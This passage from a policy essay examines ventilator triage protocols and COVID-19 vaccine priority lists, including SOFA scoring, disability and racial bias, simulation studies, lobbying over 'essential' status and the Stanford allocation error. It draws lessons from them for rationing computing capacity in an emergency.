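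All three plans rank patients by expected benefit, but they would choose different people. A fit 80-year-old with a low SOFA score is red in New York but could fall outside an Italian age limit. A 40-year-old with advanced cancer and the same score is also red in New York but would move down Pittsburgh's list. The plans disagree about what counts as benefit, and clinical measurements can't resolve that disagreement.

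### Disabled patients and their own machines

Alabama's 2010 ventilator plan had a much cruder rule, describing people with severe intellectual disabilities or advanced dementia as poor candidates for a ventilator. Disability organisations complained to the US Department of Health and Human Services in March 2020, and on 8 April the department announced a settlement in which Alabama agreed to withdraw the criteria and not put similar ones in later plans. Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Utah changed their plans that year after similar complaints.

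Other plans listed specific diagnoses because doctors believed they predicted death. Walsh and colleagues list the criteria of several such plans. A Canadian plan put people with severe cystic fibrosis in the lowest group, along with people over 80 who were even mildly frail. A Maryland plan gave patients a worse score if they had advanced neuromuscular disease. Some of these diagnoses do lower the chance of survival, so a planner who leaves them out may save fewer lives. But people with the same diagnosis can differ greatly in health, and a doctor short of time may treat the diagnosis as a judgment about a patient's quality of life. Similarly, someone who has never been able to speak will score worse on the brain component of SOFA for reasons unrelated to the emergency.

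People who use a ventilator at home had a more direct fear, that they might lose it to a stranger if they went to hospital. New York's guidelines do not apply to them until they enter a hospital, but then treat them like any other patient who needs a ventilator, even if they brought their own. The Task Force thought this struck a balance, because triaging everybody on long-term ventilation would have killed stable patients. But the rule still gave people with their own ventilators a strong reason to stay away from hospital when they were ill. The University of California Critical Care Bioethics Working Group's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Resources under Crisis Standards of Care* (2020) protects patients' own ventilators from reallocation, and Tennessee's settlement did the same. It seems right to me that emergency rules in general should not punish people for asking for help. A hospital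 that has bought its own AI servers should likewise be able to report a failure without the risk that they will be seized.

In May 2024 the same federal department issued a broader rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bars disability discrimination by organisations that take federal money. Even during a shortage, hospitals may not deny treatment because of stereotypes about disability or a belief that a disabled person's life is worth less. Doctors may still judge whether a treatment will work for a particular patient. In September 2024, Texas and 16 other states sued to overturn the rule, mainly over its provisions on gender dysphoria and on care outside institutions.

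Oregon's experience shows how hard it is to revise a plan once people start to examine it. When COVID-19 arrived, hospitals there were using a document first drafted a decade earlier, according to Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB, 2021). The state replaced it with principles on equity and an interim scoring tool. OPB's *Oregon announces long-awaited crisis care standards for hospitals as COVID-19 numbers rise* (2022) reports that the tool favoured no group, whereas other states gave an advantage to pregnant people, health workers or single parents. Officials did not want to add such preferences without asking the public.

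They then appointed the Oregon Resource Allocation Advisory Committee, which met from May 2022 to June 2023. Its members agreed that every triage method involves value judgements, even one that uses only medical data. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Crisis Care Guidance*, members most often favoured ranking patients by their chance of surviving to leave hospital, but they did not reach a consensus. Despite this, the authority itself revised the triage method in 2024.

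### How well the score predicts death

SOFA was designed to describe organ failure in patients with severe infections, and planners borrowed it for triage because hospitals already collected the data. But it puts most patients in the same group. Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation*, examined 3,707 admissions in which adults went on a ventilator at three hospitals around Rochester, New York. In 86% of them the score was 7 or less, which means a red code in New York. About 76% of those patients survived, compared with 56% of those who scored 8 to 11 and 48% of those who scored higher. The score therefore helps predict survival, but New York would have refused ventilators to the highest-scoring group, nearly half of whom survived with one.

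SOFA predicted survival less accurately for COVID-19, which often attacks the lungs and leaves the other organs working at first. Researchers usually test a score by pairing patients who died with patients who survived and counting how often the one who died had the worse score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Raschke and colleagues reported in 2021 that SOFA was right 59% of the time among 675 ventilated COVID-19 patients, and that age alone was right 66% of the time. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* reported 79% among 498 intensive-care patients during a regional surge, but that score also counted other illnesses, and fewer than half of the patients had COVID-19.

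Racial bias can arise even if every hospital applies the score honestly. In 2021, Ashana and colleagues tested SOFA on about 113,000 patients at 27 hospitals. SOFA overestimated Black patients' risk of death, and a plan based on it would have wrongly kept about 9% of them out of the top priority group. Much of the error came from creatinine, a blood measurement that SOFA uses to score kidney function. Black patients have higher creatinine on average, which gave them extra points without an equally higher risk of death. Colorado changed its version of the score that year for this reason.

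The regional study found a similar pattern, with 15.2% of Black patients in the lowest priority group compared with 8.1% of other patients, although the score predicted death about equally well for both. A reasonably accurate score can therefore still put a larger share of one group in the lowest priority category, either because it overestimates their risk of death or because they arrive sicker. Recalibrating the score can correct the overestimate. The difference in health starts long before patients reach hospital, and planners disagree about whether triage should compensate for it.

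Plans also differ in which patients they rank last. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied two sets of guidelines to patients without COVID-19. One set gave the lowest priority to 4.3% of admissions and the other to 8.9%, and the two groups were mostly different people. These patients spent only two or three days on a ventilator, so refusing them would have freed few machines.

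### Running the rules on real patients

Researchers test triage rules by simulating a shortage, because hospitals cannot ethically assign patients to different rules and compare deaths. They take patients who all received ventilators, suppose that some had not, and assume that those patients would have died.

*Protocols for Scarce Resources Draw on Ethical Principles, Empirical Data* (2021) describes how William Parker, a doctor and ethicist at the University of Chicago, and his colleagues simulated ventilator rules using data from 998 COVID-19 patients, about a third of them Black, a third Hispanic and a third white. They repeatedly drew two patients at random and gave the only ventilator to the one each rule preferred. A lottery saved the fewest lives but gave each racial group equal survival. SOFA alone and SOFA combined with other severe illnesses both saved more lives, but Black patients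 were less likely to survive under them. Choosing the younger patient saved more lives than SOFA alone but greatly reduced survival among the oldest patients. Parker and his colleague Patrick Lyons later presented this kind of evidence to Oregon's advisory committee.

Herington and colleagues used a similar method on the Rochester records. The table shows their results as extra lives saved per 1,000 patients, compared with a lottery, when there is one ventilator for every two patients.

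| Rule | All patients | White | Black | Hispanic | Extra years of life, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 29.1 | 4.4 | 101.6 | 144.2 | 3,419 |
| Colorado 2020: SOFA, other illnesses and age | 26.3 | 7.7 | 86.0 | 109.2 | 2,681 |
| Exact SOFA score | 16.6 | 12.4 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 842 |
| New York 2015: SOFA in three bands | 13.1 | 13.5 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 409 |
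| Maryland 2021: SOFA and severe illness | 8.5 | 8.1 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 423 |

Survival differed only modestly between the rules, from 36.3% under the lottery to 39.2% under the best rule, because half the patients had no ventilator under any rule. When there were nine ventilators for every ten patients, choosing the youngest saved only about 5 more lives per 1,000 than a lottery. So if a compute shortage is mild, a simple rule that people accept may be worth more than a precise one.

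The rules that saved the most lives also saved the most years of life, so the choice between these two goals, which Persad and colleagues found difficult, may matter less in practice than in theory. This happened because younger patients were more likely to survive and also had longer to live. With compute, the equivalent goals could conflict, because the fastest way to prevent outages this week might do little to prevent a disaster next year.

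New York's rule did poorly partly because its bands are so wide. Ranking patients by their exact scores saved about 3.5 more lives per 1,000 than sorting the same scores into three colour bands and drawing lots. The Task Force had chosen wide bands to avoid deciding between patients on differences that might mean nothing, but on these figures that caution leads to slightly more deaths.

The results for race are the opposite of Parker's. White patients in Rochester had slightly higher SOFA scores than Black and Hispanic patients and were about ten years older on average, so most of the rules favoured the minority groups. Herington and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the mix of patients at these hospitals. They also argue that the nearly equal results under New York's rule amount to "levelling down", meaning equality that deprives some groups of large gains without doing much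 for anyone else. That description is fair if New York's rule is compared with ranking by exact SOFA score, under which Black patients gain a lot and white patients lose almost nothing. It is less fair if the comparison is with youngest first, because white patients do noticeably worse under that rule than under New York's.

Whether a patient gets a ventilator can depend on where they fall ill. *Winning the Lottery* (Sohmer, Fridman and colleagues, 2025) applied six American protocols to nine invented patients competing for three ventilators. A 28-year-old firefighter got one under five of the protocols. A nurse with a very high SOFA score got one only under California's, because of her job, and a man with advanced multiple sclerosis got one only under New York's. Nebraska's protocol had no tie-breaker, so it could not produce a selection. According to the abstract, no two protocols agreed,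 but in the paper's results the same three patients got ventilators under Pittsburgh's protocol and a Florida hospital group's.

Walsh and colleagues have built a model that simulates the reassessments at which a patient can lose a ventilator, which neither Parker's team nor Herington's did. It compares eight strategies day by day, including first come, first served, and can allow for some patients surviving without a ventilator. They have published the method and are reporting the results separately.

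In March 2026, a 21-member panel of the Society of Critical Care Medicine considered whether hospitals short of intensive-care beds should use a formal triage tool. *Guidelines for the Allocation of Critical Care Resources to Adults* (Nates, Sicoutris and Jayaprakash, 2026) reports that the panel had too little evidence to recommend for or against using one. The simulations suggest that a tool can help, but they cannot show whether exhausted staff would apply it correctly.

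### How seldom anyone declared a crisis

New York never activated its guidelines, even in April 2020. The health system in Walsh's study owned 263 ventilators before the pandemic, and when its patients needed more, staff found other machines. New York City's health department also reported a shortage of people who could operate ventilators safely. A compute plan could have the same problem if it allocates chips to a water utility that has nobody able to use them.

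Hospitals had legal reasons to avoid open rationing. New York's guidelines are voluntary, and when the Task Force wrote them, no state law protected doctors who followed them from lawsuits. The Task Force asked legislators to provide that protection. It suggested that the protection take effect after the governor declared a disaster, the health commissioner found that there were too few ventilators, and an announcement was made that the guidelines applied. It also wanted a set procedure for ending the protection. A compute plan would need triggers like these.

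Some hospitals kept their plans private. Catholic Health, a hospital group in Buffalo, adapted New York's protocol into its own *Considerations for Allocating Medical Resources during Covid-19* (2020). The document was marked "Not for Public Distribution", which made its rules hard for patients to challenge.

Idaho declared crisis standards of care in the north on 7 September 2021, when its hospitals were full of unvaccinated COVID-19 patients, and extended them statewide nine days later. Kootenai Health, the largest hospital in the north, treated patients in a converted classroom, and hospitals postponed operations. The declaration allowed hospitals to ration care but did not require them to, and much of the result was worse care for many patients rather than formal choices between them. The state lifted the standards in most areas on 22 November and in the far north a month later.

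Elsewhere, care got worse without any declaration. In August 2021, patients at Salem Hospital in Oregon lay on trolleys in the hallways. Butler and colleagues interviewed 61 American clinicians in 2020 and found that shortages forced them to improvise decisions well before a formal plan would apply. A doctor who admits one patient to intensive care and keeps another on an ordinary ward has rationed a bed, but no committee reviews the choice and nobody records it.

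The same could easily happen with compute. A cloud company might never announce an emergency and just let some customers' requests run slowly while it answers others at once. Setting the emergency trigger too high would leave these early decisions to whoever was on shift, but lowering it too far would let companies break contracts whenever capacity got tight. A second, lower trigger that only requires the company to log whom it delays and why would help.

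### Is taking a ventilator away the same as not giving it?

Many bioethicists see no moral difference between withholding a treatment and withdrawing it. If two patients need one ventilator and the second is far more likely to survive, it seems arbitrary to let the first keep it for having arrived an hour earlier. In either case, one patient lives and one dies. *Allocation of Ventilators in a Public Health Disaster*, by Powell, Christ and Birkhead, describes New York's first plan, which proposed both withholding and withdrawing ventilators.

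Reassessment also has a practical advantage, because it lets doctors try a ventilator on patients whose chances are uncertain. If doctors could never take a ventilator back, they would have to be very sure before starting and might refuse these patients. New York's plan calls for telling families at the outset that the ventilator is a trial and that staff will remove it if the patient does not improve enough.

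Opponents reply that the usual argument for treating withdrawing a ventilator as equivalent to withholding one comes from ordinary medicine. There, doctors withdraw a ventilator because the patient would not want it or because it no longer helps. In triage, they take it from someone who may want it and might recover with it. That patient has also come to depend on the machine, and the family has been told to hope. Even someone who thinks the two acts are equivalent in principle might accept that stopping a rescue wrongs the patient in a way that not starting one does not.

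Removing ventilators also affects the people who must do it. Laudanski, an intensive-care doctor, wrote in his article with Shea and Solomon that he withdrew ventilation about once a week, after talking with colleagues and the family, and feared having to do it hourly. Another worry is that a court might regard the removal as a wilful act. The Task Force thought removal under its guidelines was not misconduct, but it could not promise a judge would agree.

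New York's rule permits withdrawing a ventilator only when the waiting patient is in a higher category. Withdrawal can happen only at fixed times, unless the patient on the machine develops an excluded condition. A patient who already has a ventilator therefore keeps it in a tie. This seems a sensible compromise, because it gives weight to the patient's reliance on the machine without letting early arrival outweigh a large difference in the chance of survival.

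Reallocation is easier to justify for compute than for ventilators, because pausing a training run kills nobody and the run can usually resume. The argument from reliance still applies to a live service, because a hospital that has moved its dispatch system onto borrowed chips may have sent home the staff who could run it by hand. An officer should therefore be more willing to take chips from a paused experiment than from a service that people are using. Grants of chips could come with a review date, like New York's trials, so that nobody assumes they are permanent.

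### What would replace SOFA for compute

The nearest equivalent to a survival score is the harm that a job would prevent per hour of chip time. Suppose two water utilities, each serving 100,000 homes, both ask for 1,000 chips for six hours. The chips would cut the first utility's chance of losing its supply for a day from 40% to 10%, and the second's from 90% to 80%. They would therefore prevent an expected 30,000 home-days without water at the first utility and 10,000 at the second. The first should get the chips even though the second is in more danger, for the same reason that New York puts a patient with a moderate risk of death ahead of one who will probably die even with treatment.

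The arithmetic is easy, but the percentages are hard to estimate. Doctors know how thousands of patients with a given SOFA score fared. Serious cyberattacks are much rarer and differ more from one another, and nobody has a comparable record of what happened to organisations that did or did not get extra compute. An officer who ranked jobs to two decimal places would be inventing most of the precision. Sorting jobs into three or four broad bands would be more honest, even though Herington's results suggest that wide bands lose some benefit.

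Missing data could bias a score. When a laboratory result is missing, the simulations treat it as normal, as hospitals tend to do. This makes the patient look healthier, which in New York strengthens the patient's claim to a ventilator. In a compute score, missing data could weaken a claim instead. A small utility that cannot afford to monitor its network will have no record of intruders, so it will look safe and be ranked last. Measuring harm in money would also create bias, because it would favour rich customers, just as selling to the highest bidder does.

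Claimants could also manipulate the score. SOFA is fairly hard to fake because much of it comes from blood tests, although its circulation points depend partly on drug doses that doctors choose. Where doctors can argue for an exception, priority matches need less closely. The Parker Healthcare Allocation Lab reports that children waiting for heart transplants often receive exceptions that raise their priority even though they are not the most likely to die. Companies would exaggerate too, so an officer should prefer facts that an outsider can check, such as how many machines run the faulty software or whether a hospital has recently practised working without that software.

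New York's five-day rule shows the risk of judging projects by their progress at reviews. A team searching for a flaw may find nothing for four days and then find it on the fifth, just as a patient's score may stay level before the patient recovers. Judging by progress would hurt safety research most, because its benefits come late. No score that anyone could check within hours would treat safety research fairly, which is a reason to allocate compute to it separately.

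Shea, Laudanski and Solomon hoped that AI would predict patients' survival better than tired doctors could. A cloud company might ask a model to score requests, but that model could be one of those under suspicion, or belong to a company with a request in the queue. Testing any score beforehand, as Herington's team did with ventilators, would be safer. A company could rank the requests from a past incident under several rules, then ask engineers who know how the incident ended which ranking would have prevented the most harm.

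## Vaccine priority lists: ranking groups by role and risk

Vaccine plans rank whole groups in advance, by age, health or job, whereas ventilator plans rank patients one at a time as they arrive. A compute plan would probably look more like a vaccine plan, because an official who has to sort thousands of requests in an afternoon will want categories. When the first COVID-19 vaccines arrived in December 2020, the United States gave early places to workers in important jobs, while the United Kingdom went mainly by age. More than twenty American industries asked for higher priority, and within weeks the federal government was urging states to simplify. Models of the epidemic suggest that the order mattered less than one would expect from how fiercely people argued over it.

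### Two lists for the same vaccines

The American list came from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). States did not have to follow it. The table counts each person only once and uses figures from *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices’ Updated Interim Recommendation for Allocation* (Dooling, Marin and colleagues, 2020).

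| Phase | Who | Millions of people |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Health care personnel (21), residents of long-term care homes (3) | 24 |
| 1b | Frontline essential workers outside health care (30), people aged 75 or over (19) | 49 |
| 1c | People aged 65 to 74 (28), people aged 16 to 64 with high-risk conditions (81), other essential workers (20) | 129 |
| 2 | Everyone else aged 16 or over | The rest |

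Health workers went first partly because they were catching the disease and partly because hospitals could not spare them. Dooling's *Phased Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccines* reports at least 243,000 infected health workers and 858 deaths among them by the end of November, and notes that staff who were ill or in quarantine could not work. Care homes had 6% of the country's cases but 40% of its deaths. Modelling for the committee suggested that vaccinating a home's staff would save more lives there than vaccinating its residents, presumably because the staff brought the virus in.

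Phase 1b was a compromise between preventing deaths and limiting disruption to society. It covered 30 million workers and everyone aged 75 or over, an age group that had died of COVID-19 at a rate of 719 per 100,000, nearly four times the rate for people aged 65 to 74. The committee approved phases 1b and 1c together by 13 votes to 1. By the end of phase 1c, about 202 million people would have had priority, roughly three-quarters of Americans aged 16 or over, so people in that last phase were ahead of only the remaining quarter.

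The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) advises the UK's health departments. Its *Advice on priority groups for COVID-19 vaccination* (2020) ranks nine groups by how many people doctors would have to vaccinate to prevent one death. Care home residents and their carers come first, then everyone aged 80 or over together with frontline health and social care workers. After that, the list goes down in five-year steps to age 50. People made extremely vulnerable by illness join the 70-to-74 group, and younger adults with other conditions that raise their risk come just after the over-65s.

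JCVI looked at deaths by occupation and decided against any further ranking by job. It estimated that its nine groups covered about 99% of preventable deaths, including those of people who caught the virus at work. A 55-year-old bus driver would get a vaccine fairly soon because of his age, while a 30-year-old police officer would wait. JCVI thought teachers, transport workers and the police might come first in a second phase, but considered that a policy question. The second phase was also ordered by age.

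### Three reasons to go first

People disagreed about whether vaccines should first protect those most likely to die, those most exposed to the virus, or those who keep services running. Age is a very good guide to who is most likely to die, because the risk of death rises exponentially with age.

The argument for ranking people by exposure rested on outbreaks in workplaces like slaughterhouses. Dooling and colleagues cite 16,233 cases and 86 deaths at 239 meat and poultry plants in 23 states during April and May 2020. In Utah, Hispanic and non-white people made up 24% of the workers in industries with outbreaks but 73% of the cases. These workers could not do their jobs from home, and under a list based on age alone, most of them would get vaccinated late.

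The third aim is instrumental value, and it can conflict with the second. ACIP talked about essential services, but it used exposure to decide which essential workers went first. It counted workers as "frontline" only if they had to work on site and within six feet of other people, so grocery and postal workers went into phase 1b, while people who run water systems, power plants and computer networks went into 1c. An engineer alone in a control room is unlikely to catch anything there, but she may be much harder to replace than a cashier.

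The disagreement was also partly about a factual question, whether the vaccine stopped transmission. If a vaccine protects only the recipient, a scarce dose is usually best given to someone likely to die if infected. If it also stops the recipient from infecting others, vaccinating a young worker who meets hundreds of people a day might save more lives. In December 2020 the JCVI lacked good evidence on transmission, which is one reason it chose to directly protect the people most at risk.

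### What the models found

Biggerstaff (2020), in *Modeling Strategies for the Initial Allocation of SARS-CoV-2 Vaccines*, compared three groups that could follow health workers: people aged 65 or over, adults with high-risk conditions and essential workers. According to Physician's Weekly, the CDC modeller told the US vaccine advisory committee (ACIP) that starting with the oldest group would prevent about 1% to 4% more deaths than starting with the others, or 2% to 11% more if the vaccine blocked disease rather than infection. Oliver (2020), summarising the work for the committee, called the differences minimal and concluded that ethics and practical considerations could settle the order. Starting vaccination before cases rose mattered more than which group went first.

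*Evaluation of the United States COVID-19 vaccine allocation strategy* (Islam, Oraby and colleagues, 2021) tested the final American order much more thoroughly. The team divided the population into 17 groups by age, health, job and living conditions. There are about 17 billion ways to put 17 groups into four phases, but most are obviously wasteful, such as those that vaccinate healthy people before otherwise identical people with a risky illness. Excluding the wasteful orders left 17.5 million, and the team simulated the epidemic to the end of 2021 under each.

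| Order | Deaths (thousands) | Years of life lost (millions) | Cases (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CDC's phases | 652 | 11.6 | 38.1 |
| Best for preventing deaths | 651 | 11.6 | 37.9 |
| Best for saving years of life | 657 | 11.5 | 37.3 |
| Best for preventing cases | 688 | 11.8 | 36.6 |

The CDC's phases, a committee's compromise, came within about 1,000 deaths of the best possible order. The choice of aim mattered more, since the order that minimised cases led to about 36,000 more deaths than the CDC's. The aim also changed where groups ranked. People over 75 with other illnesses who lived in crowded conditions belonged in the first phase if the aim was to minimise deaths, but in the last if it was to minimise infections.

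Public acceptance mattered even more. The model assumed that 30% of people would refuse the vaccine. If nobody had refused, the same phases would have led to about 580,000 deaths, or 72,000 fewer. Officials with time to spare would therefore have done far more good by persuading people to take the vaccine than by perfecting the list. The order still mattered, because a roll-out with no phases performed poorly on deaths, years of life and cases.

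Other teams disagreed about workers. *Model-informed COVID-19 vaccine prioritization strategies by age and serostatus* (Bubar, Reinholt and colleagues, 2021) found that vaccinating people over 60 first prevented the most deaths when each infected person would infect 1.3 or more others at the start of an outbreak. At 1.2 or below, starting with ages 20 to 49 prevented more deaths, and starting with them always prevented the most infections. *Vaccine rollout strategies* (Mulberry, Tupper and colleagues, 2021) adapted that model to British Columbia and added a separate group for workers with many contacts. It estimated that, in a population of 5 million, vaccinating these workers straight after the over-80s would prevent more than 200,000 infections and 600 deaths compared with continuing from oldest to youngest.

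The results differ partly because the teams had different groups to choose from. Being aged 20 to 49 is a crude substitute for having many contacts, since many people that age were working from home. The teams also made different assumptions about the epidemic. Mulberry and colleagues assumed that distancing rules would keep the virus fairly rare, so vaccinating a worker could prevent a grandmother from ever being exposed. If nearly everyone will be exposed anyway, it makes more sense to vaccinate the grandmother. *Dynamic prioritization of COVID-19 vaccines when social distancing is limited* (Buckner, Chowell and Springborn, 2021) found that older essential workers usually belonged at the front, whichever aim the team chose. Their age and their work each gave them a claim, and having both is a better reason for priority than a strong argument for only one of the aims.

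Timing matters in the same way when defenders must choose between helping a failing hospital and working on a repair that protects everyone. The repair is the better choice if they can finish it before the attackers reach most of their targets, but it may do little good after that.

### How "essential" grew

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, wrote its list of essential workers to help states decide who could keep working during stay-at-home orders, not who should be vaccinated first. Adding a company to the list let it stay open without displacing another, so there was little reason to keep anyone off. The Intercept's *Lobbyists Mobilize for Priority Access to Coronavirus Vaccine* (2020) reports that dozens of trade associations lobbied for inclusion, including those representing gun makers, coal mines, stock exchanges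 and the makers of perfume and scented candles. The department's memo did include the production of "fragrances". According to Mother Jones' *The Corporate Scramble to Get in Line for Limited Vaccine Supplies*, the list covered about 70% of the American workforce.

Vaccine planners then used this list to allocate scarce doses. According to CDC slides, there were about 87 million essential workers outside health care, and KFF Health News' *Next In Vaccine Line?* reports that ACIP had signalled it would put this broad group next. Restricting the group to people who worked on site and within six feet of others cut it to 30 million. The other 57 million went into phase 1c, although many already qualified for some other reason.

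By then the lobbying had moved to the vaccine. Transport Topics' *Uber, Others Jockey for Early COVID-19 Vaccine Access for Workers* describes groups arguing that their members were highly exposed or that society needed them at work, depending on which argument fitted. The zoo association wanted animal keepers in phase 1b and mentioned that the Georgia Aquarium alone cared for 100,000 animals. The American Bankers Association asked for bank tellers to get early access, and the press photographers' association asked the same for journalists. A trade group for drug companies pointed out that laboratory researchers could not work from home, which applied to people making opioids as well as people developing vaccines. KFF Health News' *Farmworkers, Firefighters and Flight Attendants Jockey for Vaccine Priority* reports that the Consumer Brands Association, whose members make products from toilet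 paper to soda, counted 1.7 million of their 2.3 million employees as essential.

Some of these claims were strong. The meat companies had a commercial interest in keeping their plants open, but their workers were falling ill in large numbers. Some useful trades were also left out. A city needs rubbish collection much more urgently than new perfume, but ACIP's recommendations did not include the waste and recycling industry. Claims Journal (2020) reports that the industry wrote to the CDC's director to ask for a place.

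The contest for priority continued after the federal advice because states made the final decisions. Uber's chief executive asked the governors of all 50 states to give priority to drivers and delivery workers. Bloomberg Government's *Meatpackers Press for Covid-19 Vaccine to Protect Line Workers* reports that meat companies wrote to governors three days after ACIP's vote. Cyprus Mail's *As US companies push to get workers vaccinated, states disagree* quotes a union official who expected everybody to be "jockeying for a place in line" and planned to concentrate on states like Colorado, which had ranked meat plants lower than other states had.

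*The COVID-19 “Vaccination Line”* (2021), from the health-policy research organisation KFF, compared state plans as of 11 January. Sixteen states departed from ACIP's advice on phase 1a, ten of them by adding police officers or firefighters. Of the 44 states that had updated phase 1b, only 14 followed the advice exactly. Eight widened the frontline category, and Georgia put every essential worker in it. Ten states narrowed it, sometimes to teachers alone, so lobbying did not expand the category everywhere. The most common change concerned age rather than jobs, with 23 states lowering the age limit.

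### January 2021: the switch to age

On 12 January the health secretary, Alex Azar, urged states to open vaccination to everyone aged 65 or over and to younger people with high-risk conditions. By ACIP's figures, this raised the number of people with early priority from 73 million to about 182 million. Azar blamed overly specific lists for slowing the campaign. He said it was "simply much easier" to manage appointments for everyone over 65 than for narrow categories, according to BloombergQuint's *U.S. Officials Urge States to Widen Covid Vaccine Access*.

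Azar also announced that the government would stop holding back second doses. PBS's *U.S. shifts to speed COVID-19 vaccinations; won’t hold back 2nd doses* (2021) describes this as practically doubling supply, but the Washington Post reported three days later that the reserve had already run out. WNYC's *Trump Administration Urges States To Open COVID-19 Vaccination To Everyone Over 65* describes a further plan to allocate doses to states based on how many older residents they had and how fast they were vaccinating. That would have rewarded speed, but also taken doses from places that were slow because their clinics were poor.

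Within about a week, twelve states moved people over 65 up their vaccine priority lists, bringing the number of states that had done so to 28, according to KFF's *The COVID-19 Vaccine Priority Line Continues to Change* (2021). Only 15 of the 28 were registering people of that age, and in several of them appointments were a long way off. KFF expected frontline workers to wait longer because states had put millions more people alongside or ahead of them in line. California soon announced that it would also switch from prioritizing by occupation to prioritizing by age.

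### Stanford's seven residents

Stanford Medicine, a hospital system in California, tried to set priorities more precisely than any state. It had 5,000 doses for its first round, far fewer than it had employees, so it built an algorithm to rank its staff. The first list included seven of its more than 1,300 residents and fellows, the doctors in training who did much of the work on COVID-19 wards.

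The algorithm was a simple formula that people wrote without machine learning. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) reports that the algorithm gave each employee a score from 0 to 3.48 and put those with higher scores first. According to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020), staff earned points for being under 25 or over 65. They also earned points for how common COVID-19 was in their job and department, how many tests there came back positive, and what share of the hospital's tests came from people in that job.

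Most residents got no points for age, because they were too old for the under-25 points and decades too young for the points given to older staff. They also rotated between wards, and Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) reports that they had no assigned "location" to enter in the calculation. A senior doctor over 65 who had seen patients only by video since March could therefore rank above a 30-year-old resident who spent every night in intensive care, even though nobody had decided that the senior doctor deserved the vaccine more.

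Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department, gave another explanation. She said most residents were within the first 10,000 places, but the leadership had not realised what would happen when only 5,000 doses came. A ranking that looks reasonable at one level of supply can be absurd at another, and planners can check for this by reading the names at the top.

The chief residents wrote that leaders had known of the error on Tuesday 15 December. The lists went out anyway, and on Friday the residents interrupted a photo opportunity with a protest. A manager told them, "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work." Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, declined to say whether leaders had known of a fault in the algorithm. He said the mistake was publishing lists intended for review as if they were final. Stanford apologised the same day, but PBS's *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford’s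 vaccine distribution algorithm* reports that Stanford's spokeswoman did not respond to questions about what had gone wrong.

Stanford quickly dropped the score and asked department heads for the names of the people at highest risk. Staff in emergency, intensive-care and COVID-19 units came first, then those in quieter parts of the hospital, then those in clinics or working remotely. Faculty members who already had places agreed to wait. By Monday night more than 600 residents and fellows had their first dose. Residents also got seats on hospital committees, and a public dashboard showed how many people had been vaccinated.

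The new method gave department heads, who have favourites, the kind of discretion that went badly in Seattle. It worked better at Stanford because they were answering a narrow question about exposure, which they knew a lot about, and because Stanford expected nearly 25,000 doses by the end of the year, so anyone passed over by mistake would wait only days.

### What precision costs

*What you need to know about Covid-19 vaccine distribution* (Doherty, 2021) describes states as balancing strict priority against giving as many shots as they could. Vaccine does not keep for long once the vial is open, so if the next eligible person does not turn up, the nurse can either vaccinate somebody lower on the list or throw the dose away. Some eligibility rules also take longer to check than others. A clerk can check a person's age on a driving licence in seconds, but may need a letter from an employer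 to confirm that somebody works within six feet of the public.

By 11 January 2021, about 9 million of the 25 million doses delivered had been given, according to the CDC. Azar blamed complicated rules, which probably contributed, but there were many other problems. KFF Health News' *Hospitals’ Rocky Rollout of Covid Vaccine Sparks Questions of Fairness* found that many hospital workers did not want the vaccine yet and that shipments arrived unpredictably. One small Florida hospital received 300 doses and used 30 on its own staff. The campaign had also begun just before Christmas. Most of the unused doses were in freezers and could still be given, but a month's delay at the height of the winter wave certainly led to deaths.

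Simple rules also cause problems, because when a broad group is eligible and doses are scarce, the vaccine goes to whoever gets there first. When Lee County in Florida offered vaccines to everyone over 65 in late December, older people camped overnight outside the clinics. Elsewhere, doses went to the people who could book fastest online. Age rules can also be unfair to some racial groups. Black and Hispanic Americans are younger on average than white Americans, and were more likely to work in the high-exposure jobs that lost priority in the switch to age. In the first months, white people were vaccinated at a higher rate in most states that published figures, but this gap appeared under many different priority lists, and access to clinics and trust in them were major factors.

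Comparing the UK with the United States does not show whether age rules are faster, because the two rollouts differed in other ways. By mid-April 2021, the UK had given a first dose to nearly half its population, and the United States to somewhat more than a third. But the UK had delayed second doses for up to 12 weeks, which allows more first doses, and the United States had fully vaccinated about twice as large a share of its people. The UK also has a national health service with a record of nearly every patient's age.

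Comparisons between American states are not much more reliable. The states differed in vaccine supply, clinics, and their residents' age and willingness to be vaccinated, and counties often set their own rules. States that simplified their rules often did so because they were behind, so a later improvement might have happened anyway. A convincing test would have randomly assigned similar counties to different rules, and nobody seems to have run one.

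### Sharing between countries

COVAX, an international scheme to buy and share COVID-19 vaccines, had to rank whole countries. The World Health Organization and two vaccine charities set it up in 2020. In its first stage, each participating country would receive doses in proportion to its population, at roughly the same pace, until it had enough for 20% of its people. Countries with worse outbreaks or weaker health systems would get more only after that stage.

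In September 2020 Ezekiel Emanuel, Govind Persad and colleagues proposed an alternative in the journal *Science*, which they called the Fair Priority Model. They objected that equal shares for countries are not equal treatment of people. A country with almost no virus would get as many doses per head as one whose hospitals were overflowing. Their model has three phases:

1. Doses go where each would prevent the most years of life lost to early death, measured against one standard life expectancy so that poor countries do not lose out for having shorter lives.
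2. Planners also count the poverty and lost income that vaccination would prevent.
3. Countries with the highest transmission go first, until everywhere can return to normal.

The model fits the purpose of vaccines better, but it needs forecasts of how many deaths a dose would prevent in each country, and governments would dispute those forecasts. It could also appear to reward a government for letting the virus spread. COVAX's rule needs only a census, and it gave every government something to show its voters, which matters when membership is voluntary.

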